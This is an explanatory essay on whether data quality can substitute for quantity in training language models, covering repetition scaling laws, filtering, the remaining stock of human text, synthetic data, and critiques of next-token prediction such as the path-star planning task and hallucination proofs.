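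"Quality" refers to several different things. A heating engineer's textbook is more often correct than a forum thread about a leaking boiler, and it contains more information per page. The thread has wrong guesses, jokes and repeated advice, but it also shows how people describe a fault when they don't know its name, and which repairs didn't work. The textbook is better training data for a model meant to pass engineering exams, but the thread may be more useful for one meant to help people at home.

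Quality also depends on what the model has already learned. A page of long division can teach a small model something but a large one nothing, while advanced mathematics may be useful only to the large model. Variety depends on the whole collection of documents. The tenth textbook on boilers may be as accurate as the first, but a model already trained on the other nine will learn little from it.

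Even whether data suits a model's intended use is hard to judge by reading it. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that computer code can help a model with ordinary language. They trained models with 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens and replaced part of the English text with Python code. The average score on 19 language tasks didn't fall until code made up more than half of the tokens. Scores on two of the tasks, one of which involved reasoning about simple stories, jumped as soon as the researchers added any code. They suggest that code may teach a model to keep track of a changing situation over a long stretch of text. Writing a novel also requires this, so code might help even a model meant to write fiction, although the experiment didn't test that.

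"Twice the quality" therefore has no scale, just like "twice as good a report". Researchers can instead measure *effective data*, the amount of fresh text that would have improved the model as much as the text it actually received. Effective data can double because it has a true zero and a unit (one fresh token). The measurement applies only to the model, the training method and the loss or test used in the comparison.

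### What a second reading is worth

The scaling laws in common use come from training runs with plentiful text that the model read once, as Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, point out. To extend the Chinchilla law to repeated text, Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that each further reading is worth slightly less than the one before, by a constant proportion. Adding up the readings gives a geometric series, which they approximate as

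D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the effective data. The constant R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value. Fitting R* to 182 of the study's more than 400 training runs gave 15.4.

They also fitted a simpler version, in which R* came out at 2.9. The two values give very different answers for heavy repetition:

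| Passes over the text | Effective data if R* is 15.4 | Effective data if R* is 2.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 3.9 |
| No limit | 16.4 | 3.9 |

The estimate of about 15 is measured in passes over fresh text of the same length. The two versions give different estimates because a large model trained on little text can do badly due to either repeated text or surplus parameters. The main version lets both lose value, while the simpler one attributes the whole loss to the repeats. The main version fits only modestly better, explaining 78% of the variation compared with 74%, so the estimate of about 15 is much less certain than its decimal places suggest.

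Whether tokens are fresh or repeated matters less for the first few passes over the data. Muennighoff and colleagues trained one model with 8.7 billion parameters on 178 billion fresh tokens, and another of the same size on four passes over 44 billion tokens. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats without a fitted law. For each repeated run, they found how much fresh text would have given a same-sized model the same loss. If two passes over a billion tokens match one pass over 1.9 billion fresh tokens, each repeated token is worth 0.9 of a fresh one. Tokens in a second pass were worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens each, which agrees well with the older formula.

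Later passes lost value faster. With up to 20 processed tokens per parameter, the average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four or five passes. By that measure, five passes are worth about three passes over fresh data, while the formula with R* at 15.4 gives 4.5. Models that processed 300 tokens per parameter reached the halfway point at about ten passes. The largest model in this experiment had 361 million parameters, far fewer than leading models have, but Chai and Xiong found that the halfway point hardly depended on model size.

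### When another pass makes the model worse

In the 2023 formula, extra passes over the data can stop helping but can't make a model worse. Real models can *overfit*, meaning they learn the particular wording of their training text at the expense of patterns that apply to new text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw overfitting but left most of the affected runs out of their fit, because they expected better training settings to prevent it.

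Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, instead added a penalty to the Chinchilla law. In its simplest form, it is

penalty = P × R × N / U

where P is a fitted constant and N is the number of parameters. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and the size of the model, and shrinks as the amount of unique text grows. Even this simple version fitted the results much better than the 2023 formula, including the results that Muennighoff and colleagues had published.

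Lovelace and colleagues then trained the models chosen using each law. With 500 million unique tokens and 10¹⁹ FLOP, the model chosen using the ordinary Chinchilla law had 390 million parameters, was trained for eight passes over the text, and reached a perplexity of 18.95. With twice the compute, the chosen model had 700 million parameters and was trained for ten passes, but its perplexity was worse, at 20.44. Using their own law for the bigger budget, they trained a much larger model for only three passes, and its perplexity was 17.73. That was only 4% lower than they had achieved using the same law with half the compute.

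Chai and Xiong also found that how much repeating text raises the loss, relative to training on fresh text, depends on the number of extra passes divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. Doubling the size of a model while keeping the text and the number of passes the same roughly doubles this increase. This explains why the best number of passes over a fixed body of text fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Of the runs with repeated text that they could compare with a single pass over the same text, about a quarter ended with a higher loss.

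The arrangement of repeats also affects the loss. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, training on one portion of the text several times before moving on to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the same repeats evenly. In an earlier study that Muennighoff and colleagues cite, repeating 0.1% of the training data 100 times made models significantly worse. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, found that the damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. Adding copies of pages that a collection already contains can therefore make it less useful, even though it has more tokens.

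### Using extra compute to learn more from the same text

The limit on repetition depends on the training method as well as the text. *Weight decay* shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every step, which discourages memorisation. Lovelace and colleagues found that making weight decay ten times as strong as usual cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%.

Kim and colleagues asked how well a model could do with only 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. With ordinary training, making more passes over the text or adding parameters eventually raised the loss, and the lowest loss they reached was about 3.75. When they tuned the weight decay for each model size, up to about 30 times the usual strength, the loss kept falling as the models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43.

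Training several models separately and averaging their predictions, a method called *ensembling*, worked better still. Kim and colleagues estimated that an unlimited number of models of unlimited size would reach a loss of 3.17, and that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match this. That figure is partly extrapolated, but the best ensemble they built, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched ordinary training on 3.75 times as much text.

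Running many models for every answer takes a lot of compute, so the researchers had an ensemble of eight models generate text and then trained a single small model on a mixture of that text and the original text. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

In a separate experiment on mathematics, an ensemble built from an existing model and trained on repeated passes over 4 billion tokens of specialised text averaged 40.6% on three tests. A single model trained in the usual way on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. Repeated passes and ensembling more than made up for having about one-eighteenth as much text.

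It's uncertain how far these gains carry over to leading models. Kim and colleagues repeated the main experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and saw similar gains, but Qwen3's training set was over 20,000 times larger. The type of model may also matter. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in missing words anywhere in a passage, gained more from repeated text than ordinary models did. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) treats strong regularisation, ensembling and its own method as competing ways to use compute once natural text has run out.

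### Choosing better text

Filtering discards part of the text in the hope that a model will learn more from each remaining token. Muennighoff and colleagues started with 178 billion tokens of web text and used a model trained on Wikipedia to rate each document. They kept the quarter that this model predicted best, about 44 billion tokens, and trained on it for almost two passes. The resulting model did better on their language tasks than one trained on unfiltered text. Another filter removed documents that shared a run of 100 characters, which left 21 billion tokens for four passes of training. This didn't improve the scores, although removing duplicates may have benefits that the tasks didn't measure, such as less memorisation. Filtering helped more on a noisier collection of web text.

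Researchers can't use loss to decide which filter is best, because each filter changes the text that the model learns to predict. They compare test scores instead, so the choice of test partly determines what counts as good text.

Two projects from 2024 improved language models by filtering their training data. DataComp-LM began with 240 trillion tokens of raw web text. Its best filter selected pages that resembled answers written for AI assistants and popular posts from a forum where people explain things simply. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2.6 trillion tokens of the result did about as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B on an average of 53 tests, with 6.6 times less compute, though other differences between the two models may explain some of that difference. FineWeb-Edu used a classifier that rated pages for their educational value, and kept 1.3 trillion tokens out of 15 trillion.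 Models trained on it did much better on exam-style tests of knowledge and reasoning. The two projects used different standards of quality, and both filters worked on the tests that their designers had chosen.

A strict filter eventually backfires because too little text remains. Suppose a developer has a trillion tokens and enough compute to process a trillion. If the developer keeps only part of the text, the model must read that part several times. The repetition formula shows how much better the chosen text must be, per token, just to break even:

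| Text kept | Passes | Required advantage if R* is 15.4 | Required advantage if R* is 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best quarter | 4 | 1.07 times | 1.4 times |
| Best tenth | 10 | 1.3 times | 2.6 times |
| Best hundredth | 100 | 6 times | 26 times |

Keeping the best quarter of the text seems a safe choice, but keeping only the best hundredth rarely could be. The right choice also depends on compute. If the developer has enough compute to process four trillion tokens, training can go through the unfiltered text four times or the best quarter sixteen times. To justify the filtering, the best quarter must then be 1.4 times as good as the unfiltered text, rather than 1.07 times, even with the more favourable constant. A filter that works well in a small experiment can therefore be too strict for a large run. This calculation leaves out overfitting, which would make strict filters look worse.

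Selecting predictable text, as the Wikipedia-based filter did, may have another drawback. Chai and Xiong found that more predictable text loses its value faster when a model trains on it repeatedly.

### How much human text is left

Developers built almost all large language models with data from the public web, as OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* points out. A great deal of writing, such as private messages and company documents, isn't on the public web. The article rejects the claim that AI has run out of data. Elon Musk said that AI training had already used up "the cumulative sum of human knowledge", according to TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*, and Ilya Sutskever has likewise spoken of "peak data".

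The most careful estimate of the public stock of human-written text is still that of Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), whose *Will we run out of data?* puts it at about 300 trillion tokens. They counted only text good enough for training and adjusted the total for repeated passes, so multiplying it by another factor for repetition would be double counting. Epoch AI reports a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. The interval is wide because the estimate depends on how much of the web is worth training on and how many times.

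Villalobos and colleagues expected models to use the entire stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. This would happen sooner if developers *overtrained* their models, which means training a small model on much more text than the Chinchilla law recommends so that it is cheaper to run. Kim and colleagues mention models trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter, 100 times the Chinchilla ratio.

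A stock of 300 trillion tokens would allow about three doublings of Qwen3's 36 trillion, or between one and a half and almost five at the ends of the confidence interval. The comparison is rough because some of Qwen3's text came from other models. Under the two fits of the Chinchilla law, each doubling of fresh text lowers the part of the loss due to limited text by 18% or 22%. Increasing the text more than eightfold, from 36 trillion tokens to 300 trillion, would therefore cut that part by about half, which is a useful gain.

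The share of the web that counts as usable matters at least as much as the web's total size. Dynomight estimated its effect when large training sets held about a trillion tokens. If careful filtering yielded at most about 10 trillion useful tokens, the reducible loss could never fall below about 40% of the best models' level at the time. With 500 trillion useful tokens, it could fall to 13%.

The stock also varies greatly between languages. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028. Muennighoff and colleagues consider 100 million tokens a realistic amount of filtered text for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. A model can apply some of what it learns in one language to another, but English text won't contain everything that people write about in Basque.

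### Text written by models

If human text runs short, models can generate more text for training. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that training each new model on the output of the one before can cause *model collapse*. *더 배울 것 없는 AI, 인간 필요 없어질까*, an article in the South Korean newspaper 아시아경제, describes how rare cases disappeared first and how, within a few generations, the models lost the range of the original text and produced nonsense.

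Rare cases can be lost when models learn from other models' output. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a certain disease, and a model writes a thousand new documents, each with the same one-in-a-thousand chance of mentioning it. There is a 37% chance that none of them does. If that happens and the next model learns only from those documents, it will never encounter the disease, and neither will later models trained the same way. Even if some of the documents do mention the disease, it could still be lost in the next generation.

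If every training set keeps the original documents, the disease can become rarer in the data but can't vanish. Kim and colleagues' results support mixing generated and original text. They trained a model with 300 million parameters, had it generate text, and trained a new model of the same size from scratch on the generated and original text together. The new model reached a loss of about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best single model of that size trained directly on the original text.

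Kim and colleagues cite a theory of how a model can learn more from a copy's output than the copy knew. In this theory, the new model in effect combines what the first one learned with what it learns itself, much as an ensemble does. The generated text contained no new facts about the world, but it was a way to use more compute to learn from the same 200 million tokens. Kim and colleagues also note that an earlier study favourable to generated text, by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, didn't compare models with equal compute or equal data, so some of the apparent benefit could have had other causes.

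So collapse is a danger of one way of using generated text, and it doesn't show that generated text is useless. But to replace new human text, generated text must also teach the model something, which depends largely on whether anyone can check it. Musk raised the same problem when he asked how to tell a hallucinated answer from a real one.

In mathematics and programming, a developer can often tell whether a model's output is correct. Suppose a model writes correct programs 30% of the time, and automatic tests accept every correct program and 2% of the incorrect ones. About 96% of the accepted programs are then correct. The tests add information that the model didn't reliably have, so the accepted programs can be better training material than its typical output. A proof checker is even more reliable, if the statement it checks is the intended one.

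Reports have no such test. Suppose 30% of a model's reports are good, and a judge accepts 90% of the good ones and 30% of the poor ones. Then only 56% of the accepted reports are good. The judge's errors are probably also systematic. If it gives higher scores to reports with attractive charts, the next model will learn to make attractive charts, and adding more reports will reinforce the mistake.

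Checking answers doesn't guarantee the other kinds of quality. A program could generate and verify a billion additions, but a model that can already add would gain nothing from them. As in reinforcement learning, the useful problems are varied ones that the model solves only some of the time. In these fields, developers may run short of good problems before they run short of text.

### Whether quality can replace quantity

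Better data can replace more data up to a point. A good filter lets a developer reach the same test scores with much less text and compute, until so little text remains that repeating it cancels the benefit. Quality therefore does limit the supply of useful data, but that limit changes when developers find better filters or learn to get more from each page.

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that using a better training method has the same effect as multiplying the amount of text. As the amount of text increased, the loss fell at almost the same rate with every method, so the best method had about the same effect as five times the text at each size they tested. If that holds for larger training sets, developers should apply the better method and also keep looking for more text. But the better method doesn't make the next doubling of text more effective. A fivefold gain equals about 2.4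 doublings, and in their experiments it lowered the reducible loss by only about a third.

If the text required doubles every year, a fivefold gain postpones a shortage by only a little over two years. The estimated stock of human text is three doublings larger than Qwen3's training set, which adds another three years. Developers could delay the shortage further by putting more of their compute into reinforcement learning or longer reasoning, but those also have diminishing returns.

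Generated data could raise the limit most where a program can check the results, because the number of useful examples then doesn't depend on how much people have written. For open-ended work, developers still need people who can recognise a good result. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University quoted by 아시아경제, says that the cost of producing difficult, expertly labelled data is rising steeply. A developer could quickly double the number of generated reports, but doubling the number that experts have judged carefully would take about twice as much of their time.

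## Whether next-token prediction sets a limit

Some critics think that neither more data nor better data can make up for training a model on the wrong objective. Developers still start from models trained to predict the next token, and if that is the wrong objective, doubling data and compute may bring a model no closer to human thought. The sceptic's sixth premise, that the training objective or the architecture limits capability, depends on whether these critics are right.

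### Four things that critics run together

People who call a language model "just a next-token predictor" may be objecting to any of four things. The *training objective* is the task the model is trained on, predicting the next token. The *output method* is how the finished model writes, adding one token at a time to the text so far. The *architecture* is the design of the network. Nearly all large language models are *transformers*, which pass the text through a stack of layers and let the calculation for each token draw on every token before it. The *material* is what the model learns from, which in pretraining is mostly text.

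Researchers can change a model's architecture, training objective, output method or training data without changing the others. Mamba, an architecture that keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every token, can be trained on the same objective as a transformer. A model can learn by predicting several tokens at once and still write one at a time. A transformer can also learn from images. An argument against the output method or against training on text therefore doesn't show that the objective is wrong or that transformers can't learn.

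### What a model can learn by predicting text

The main argument for next-token prediction is that predicting text well can require modelling whatever produced it. Suppose a receipt lists twelve prices and ends with the total. A model that has learned the format of receipts can predict that the total will have two decimal places, but to give the right number a high probability, it has to add up the prices. Similarly, predicting the diagnosis at the end of a doctor's notes takes some knowledge of medicine.

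The ability of the people who wrote the text doesn't limit what next-token prediction can require of a model. For example, a till calculates the total on a receipt, and the cashier might not have been able to do the sum mentally, so a perfect predictor would have to be better at arithmetic than the cashier. But training may not produce that ability, because a model can lower its loss a long way by learning habits of wording, and getting a single total right hardly changes the average loss.

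Writing one token at a time rules out nothing in principle. For any set of probabilities over whole texts, the chain rule of probability gives

p(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ) = p(r₁) × p(r₂ | r₁) × … × p(rₙ | r₁ … rₙ₋₁)

where r₁ to rₙ are the tokens. The right-hand side is a series of next-token predictions, so a good enough next-token predictor could reproduce any pattern of writing, including the writing of someone who plans carefully. People also produce one word at a time, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out.

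The chain rule shows only that a suitable predictor exists. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proved that for any function a computer program can calculate efficiently, there is a set of training texts from which even a *linear* next-token predictor, which is far simpler than a transformer, will learn to approximate the function. A linear predictor that must answer at once can't even compute whether exactly one of two switches is on, but it can calculate far more complex functions by writing down intermediate results and reading them back.

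One of Malach's examples is parity. Given n switches, the model must say whether an odd number of the switches in a hidden subset are on. If the training data contains only the switch settings and the answers, common training methods may need a number of steps that grows as 2ⁿ. If the data also includes the intermediate calculations, the problem becomes easy to learn, and those calculations need only be about log n tokens long.

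Malach also trained a simple network on worked examples of long multiplication. The network had no attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer look back at earlier tokens. It got 96.9% of four-digit multiplications exactly right when tested on pairs of numbers it hadn't trained on. In an earlier study, GPT-4 got 5.3% right.

The proof has two demanding conditions. The training texts must spell out the intermediate steps, whose number grows with the program's running time, and such texts must be available. The proof constructs them by simulating a program that already computes the function. This is easy for multiplication, but nobody has a program that writes excellent product reports. Malach concludes that if some program could achieve artificial general intelligence, a next-token predictor could in theory learn to do the same from the right data. That is a good answer to the claim that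 next-token prediction makes general intelligence impossible, but it leaves open whether human text is the right data, since people usually publish their conclusions without most of the thinking that led to them.

### Errors that build up as a model writes

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has made the best-known argument against generating answers one token at a time. He assumes that each new token has about the same chance of taking the answer off course, and that the answer can't get back on course. The chance of a correct answer then shrinks exponentially with its length, by the same formula that applies to long tasks. With a 1% chance of error per token, a 200-token answer has about an 87% chance of containing at least one error.

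The formula fits a task with exactly one correct answer, such as copying a long number. A report can be worded in many acceptable ways, so an unexpected token is usually not an error. The chance of error also varies greatly from token to token. The end of a long word is nearly certain once the model has written the beginning, while a few tokens, such as those in the first step of a proof, can determine whether the whole answer is right.

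Errors can also influence one another. In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, earlier mistakes led ordinary models to make more of them, so those models did worse than the formula assumes. Reasoning models weren't affected. If a reasoning model corrects 95% of its errors, only a twentieth remain, and it can write about 20 times as much with the same reliability.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, add that LeCun's argument assumes the model is very good at each single step. If so, the model has learned a good plan and makes mistakes only in carrying it out, and a separate program that checks the work and backtracks might be enough to correct them. This reply is weaker for open-ended work, where both the model and the program may miss a mistake. Even so, LeCun's argument can't establish a fixed limit on length, because it doesn't rule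 out lowering the error rate or getting better at correcting mistakes.

### A task that next-token training fails to teach

Bachmann and Nagarajan think the objective itself has a more serious problem. During training, a model always continues from the correct text, a method called *teacher forcing*, but a finished model continues from its own words. If the right answer is "4, 8, 2, 7", the model learns to predict the 2 from the question and "4, 8". The correct beginning of an answer can make the rest so easy to predict that the model never learns to find the answer by itself.

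They tested this with a *path-star* graph, in which several separate arms lead out from one central point. The model reads a shuffled list of links, a starting point and a goal, and must write the path between them. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives a small example with these links:

2→7, 4→5, 1→3, 8→2, 4→9, 10→6, 4→8, 9→1, 5→10

The start is 4 and the goal is 7. The puzzle is easy to solve backwards, because 7 comes from 2, 2 from 8, and 8 from 4, so the path is 4, 8, 2, 7. Working forwards involves only one real choice, whether to go from 4 to 8, 5 or 9.

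During training, a model that has been given "4, 8" can predict 2 by finding the link that starts with 8, and then 7 by finding the link that starts with 2. It can predict everything after the first choice this way, without using the path's destination. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

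Once the model has learned the shortcut, it learns nothing about planning from the later tokens. It has to learn the first choice from the feedback on the first token alone. Choosing correctly requires combining several lookups, and getting most of them right is no better than guessing. If each lookup has five possible operations, a path of three lookups has 125 possible combinations, and a path of ten has nearly 10 million. In each case, only one combination gives useful feedback.

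Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two transformers and a Mamba model on 200,000 examples. The models learned to reproduce the training answers, but on new graphs of the same shape they chose the right arm about as often as random guessing would, half the time with two arms and a fifth with five. Mamba also failed, so the transformer architecture wasn't the cause.

Further tests supported the explanation. When the researchers supplied the first step of a randomly chosen arm, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, even if it was the wrong one. Models that learned to write the path backwards solved the task easily. When the researchers replaced the correct beginning of the answer with uninformative tokens during training, most models failed to learn even the training examples, but on some easier graphs, some models learned the first choice too.

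They suspect that the problem extends to writing stories, though they didn't test this. An author may have to think of a character's history before writing the opening conflict, even if the history appears later in the book. A model that reads the conflict and the history can predict the ending without learning how the author planned all three.

### How general the failure is

Frydenlund reproduced the failure but found that the shortcut wasn't the whole explanation. Models also failed when they trained only on the first choice, with no later tokens to exploit. The puzzle's format also mattered. When the puzzle gave the start and goal before the graph and listed each arm's links together, models with ordinary next-token training learned the task in every trial, with two to five arms.

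*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) later showed that models can learn the task with the links fully shuffled. One method was to hide parts of the correct answer during training. If the model sees "4, blank" and must predict 2, it can't use the shortcut and has to work back one step from 7. Learning this smaller version of the problem helps the model with the full one. Frydenlund calls the broader claim about next-token prediction unfounded, or at least extremely limited. But the methods worked less well as the arms grew longer and more numerous.

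A different change let a model succeed on much larger graphs. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) had the model memorise one graph instead of reading a new one in each question. The model trained on all the links and on the complete paths for some of the arms, then had to find the way to goals whose complete paths it had never seen. On graphs of up to 50,000 points, it chose the first step with up to 100% accuracy, even when that was the only part of the path it had trained on.

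The model succeeded because its internal representations of points on the same arm were similar. It could therefore choose the first point on the path by its similarity to the goal, without tracing as many as ten links. The training did not require this arrangement. It appeared even when the model trained only on single links, although storing each link separately would have been easier to learn. So a model can learn the overall structure of something by next-token prediction even when each training example shows only a small part of it. The direct evidence is limited to artificial graphs.

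Bachmann and Nagarajan found a real failure, but it doesn't show that next-token training can't teach planning. Whether a model learns to plan depends on how the text presents the problem and on whether the relevant facts are in the question or in the model's memory.

### Training models to predict further ahead

In *multi-token prediction*, a model learns to predict several upcoming tokens from the same position. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares this with next-token prediction. All the models wrote one token at a time when tested, so any difference in results came from the training.

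On path-star graphs with two arms, ordinary next-token models stayed at 50% accuracy, the level of chance, however much training data they had, so doubling the data did not help. Changing the training objective so that the model predicted one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 examples.

The researchers explain why in a simplified case where the path has only three points. The second token ahead is the goal, which the model has already read in the question. Learning to predict it teaches the model's first layer to look at the goal, and the next layer can then find the link that leads there. With ordinary training, the two layers fail to learn their parts because they have to learn them together from a single signal.

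The benefit also appeared on a task without this shortcut. Huang and colleagues made another puzzle in which the path branches at every point, so knowing the previous step never reveals the next. Next-token models did improve on this puzzle with more data and parameters, but multi-token models were still better in most settings, especially when data or model size was limited.

They also tried two harder kinds of problem. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. In 3-SAT, it must choose true or false for each of several variables so that a list of conditions holds.

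| Tokens predicted at once | Countdown | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 60.3% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 28.2% |
| 3 | 63.2% | 69.5% |
| 7 | 64.9% | 87.5% |

The gain is enormous on one task and small on the other, so it would be a mistake to expect the same improvement everywhere.

Open-ended tasks may have the same problem in a milder form. Someone inventing a pun about the shoes that spies wear has to think of "sneakers" before writing the question. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on simple versions of such tasks. In one, the model learned connections between items in training, then had to name two items followed by the item that connects them. Its score was the share of its answers that were valid, different from one another and absent from the training data.

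Training a 2-billion-parameter model to predict several tokens together raised this score on all four tasks, and the model copied less from its training data. But Nagarajan and colleagues say their finding is about inefficient use of data. Next-token models did learn the tasks, but less well, so more data might make up some of the difference. The score also doesn't measure most of what makes a pun or a research idea good.

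Predicting further ahead also has drawbacks. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that several multi-token objectives made models noticeably worse at predicting the next token. Models trained with the paper's own method, which has them predict their next internal state, solved close to 100% of the path-star graphs tested.

The large models DeepSeek-V3 and Ling-V2 already use multi-token prediction, according to *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), but *NITP* (2026) still describes next-token prediction as the dominant objective. Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction also look ahead to some extent. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) cites experiments in which researchers tried to read upcoming tokens from a model's internal state. The researchers found little evidence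 of those tokens in small models and a modest amount in larger ones, so scaling may also help models look ahead.

### What a transformer can work out before it writes

Another argument for a limit is that a transformer has a fixed number of layers and passes the text through them once to produce each token. A model with 80 layers does 80 rounds of calculation, one after another, whether the next token is the end of a common word or the answer to a hard sum. If a problem needs more consecutive steps than the layers can carry out, the model can't solve it in one pass, however much text it was trained on. A larger model may have more layers, but the number is still fixed.

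Some problems need relatively few layers because each layer can combine what the previous one found. Frydenlund proved that the number of layers theoretically needed to trace an arm of a path-star graph grows only with the logarithm of the arm's length. The models that failed on short arms had enough layers, so they failed because they didn't learn how to trace the arms.

Written reasoning removes the fixed limit because a model can read each intermediate result it writes and build on it in the next pass. An 80-layer model that writes a thousand tokens of reasoning gets 80,000 rounds of calculation. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite proofs that transformers can solve more kinds of problem when they write a chain of reasoning. The model must still have learned useful steps.

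Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", telling it to give only the number. In ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word letter by letter and got the correct answer, 1. Part of the difficulty was that the model receives the word in pieces such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as separate letters.

Researchers reported in June 2026 that models' time horizons doubled every 373 days when the models had to answer without written reasoning, compared with every 182 days when they could reason in writing. Over two years, these rates would multiply the horizons by about 4 and 16, respectively. Models therefore kept improving without written reasoning, but more slowly. These rates describe change over time, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from data or compute.

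Another drawback of reasoning in words is that the model has to turn its calculation into a single token at each step before it goes back to the first layer. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) let a model run several extra rounds on its internal state before it chose certain tokens, and trained these rounds to predict the tokens ahead. On mazes, Sudoku and a test of logical reasoning, this worked much better than ordinary training. So developers can change the fixed amount of calculation per token in the usual design while keeping the transformer.

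### Why training produces some false statements

Kalai and colleagues, three of the four at OpenAI, proved that a model will make some errors after pretraining even if its training text contains none. The proof applies to any model that learns to match the distribution of a body of text, not only to transformers or next-token predictors. So although people often take false statements as evidence that a next-token predictor has no concept of truth, this source of error isn't specific to next-token prediction.

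They compare writing true statements with the task of sorting statements into true and false. A model can do the sorting by calling a statement true whenever it gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The result is roughly

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting

with small corrections. The sorting test uses equal numbers of true and false statements. If a model would wrongly sort 10% of them, it should produce errors at least about 20% of the time when it writes such statements.

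Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can't infer them from others, just as nobody can infer a stranger's birthday from their name. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Their reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's idea that the number of facts seen only once indicates how many the sample has missed altogether. Similarly, a birdwatcher who keeps seeing new species can assume there are more to see.

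More text reduces errors about rarely mentioned facts only gradually. A second mention of someone's birthday makes a model less likely to get it wrong, and Einstein's birthday appears so often that models seldom do. But a larger collection of text also includes new people who are mentioned only once.

The proof holds only if the model is *calibrated*, which here means roughly that the probabilities it gives match how often things occur in the training text. Pretraining encourages calibration, but later training can change it. Kalai and colleagues say that such errors are inevitable only for pretrained models. A system that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, used a calculator for sums, and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make no false statements.

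"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the persistence of false statements largely to how models are tested. Nine of the ten popular tests it reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores higher by guessing. The paper proposes that test instructions state a penalty for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and "I don't know" scores 0, answering is worthwhile only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. This could lead to more honest answers, but it wouldn't increase what the model knows.

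An earlier result by Kalai and Vempala has a different limitation. *Innovation* (2026) explains that their framework counts a statement as a fact only if it belongs to the source of the training documents. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore be hallucinating whenever it stated something absent from Wikipedia, even a correct new discovery. Such a theorem can't show that next-token predictors are unable to discover anything true.

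### What a child sees and what a model reads

LeCun also argues that text contains too little information to teach a system how the world works. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports his estimate that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through vision alone. He puts all the text on the internet at about the same amount, which would take a person around 400,000 years to read.

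LeCun has used different numbers at different times. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) records an earlier version of the estimate, which assumed that the child had been awake for 16,000 hours and that each of 2 million optic nerve fibres carried 10 bytes a second. That gives about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes, which LeCun put at 50 times the data used for the biggest models. The newer version assumes only 1 byte a second per fibre, or 2 million bytes (16 megabits) a second in all. Other estimates of what the optic nerves carry are lower still, at about 1 to 10 megabits a second.

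For text, the newer version assumes about 20 trillion tokens of 3 bytes each, or 60 trillion bytes. The table applies each rate to the same 16,000 hours.

| Rate for both optic nerves | Visual data by age four, in trillions of bytes | Compared with 60 trillion bytes of text |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million bytes a second | 1,150 | 19 times |
| 2 million bytes a second | 115 | 1.9 times |
| 10 megabits a second | 72 | 1.2 times |
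| 1 megabit a second | 7 | 0.12 times |

The arithmetic is right, and "about the same" is a fair summary of the middle rows. But the answer depends almost entirely on the assumed rate, which varies by a factor of 160. LeCun's figure for text, 10¹⁴ bytes, also describes one model's training set better than it describes the internet. Villalobos and colleagues estimated 300 trillion tokens, which at 3 bytes a token would be nine times as much.

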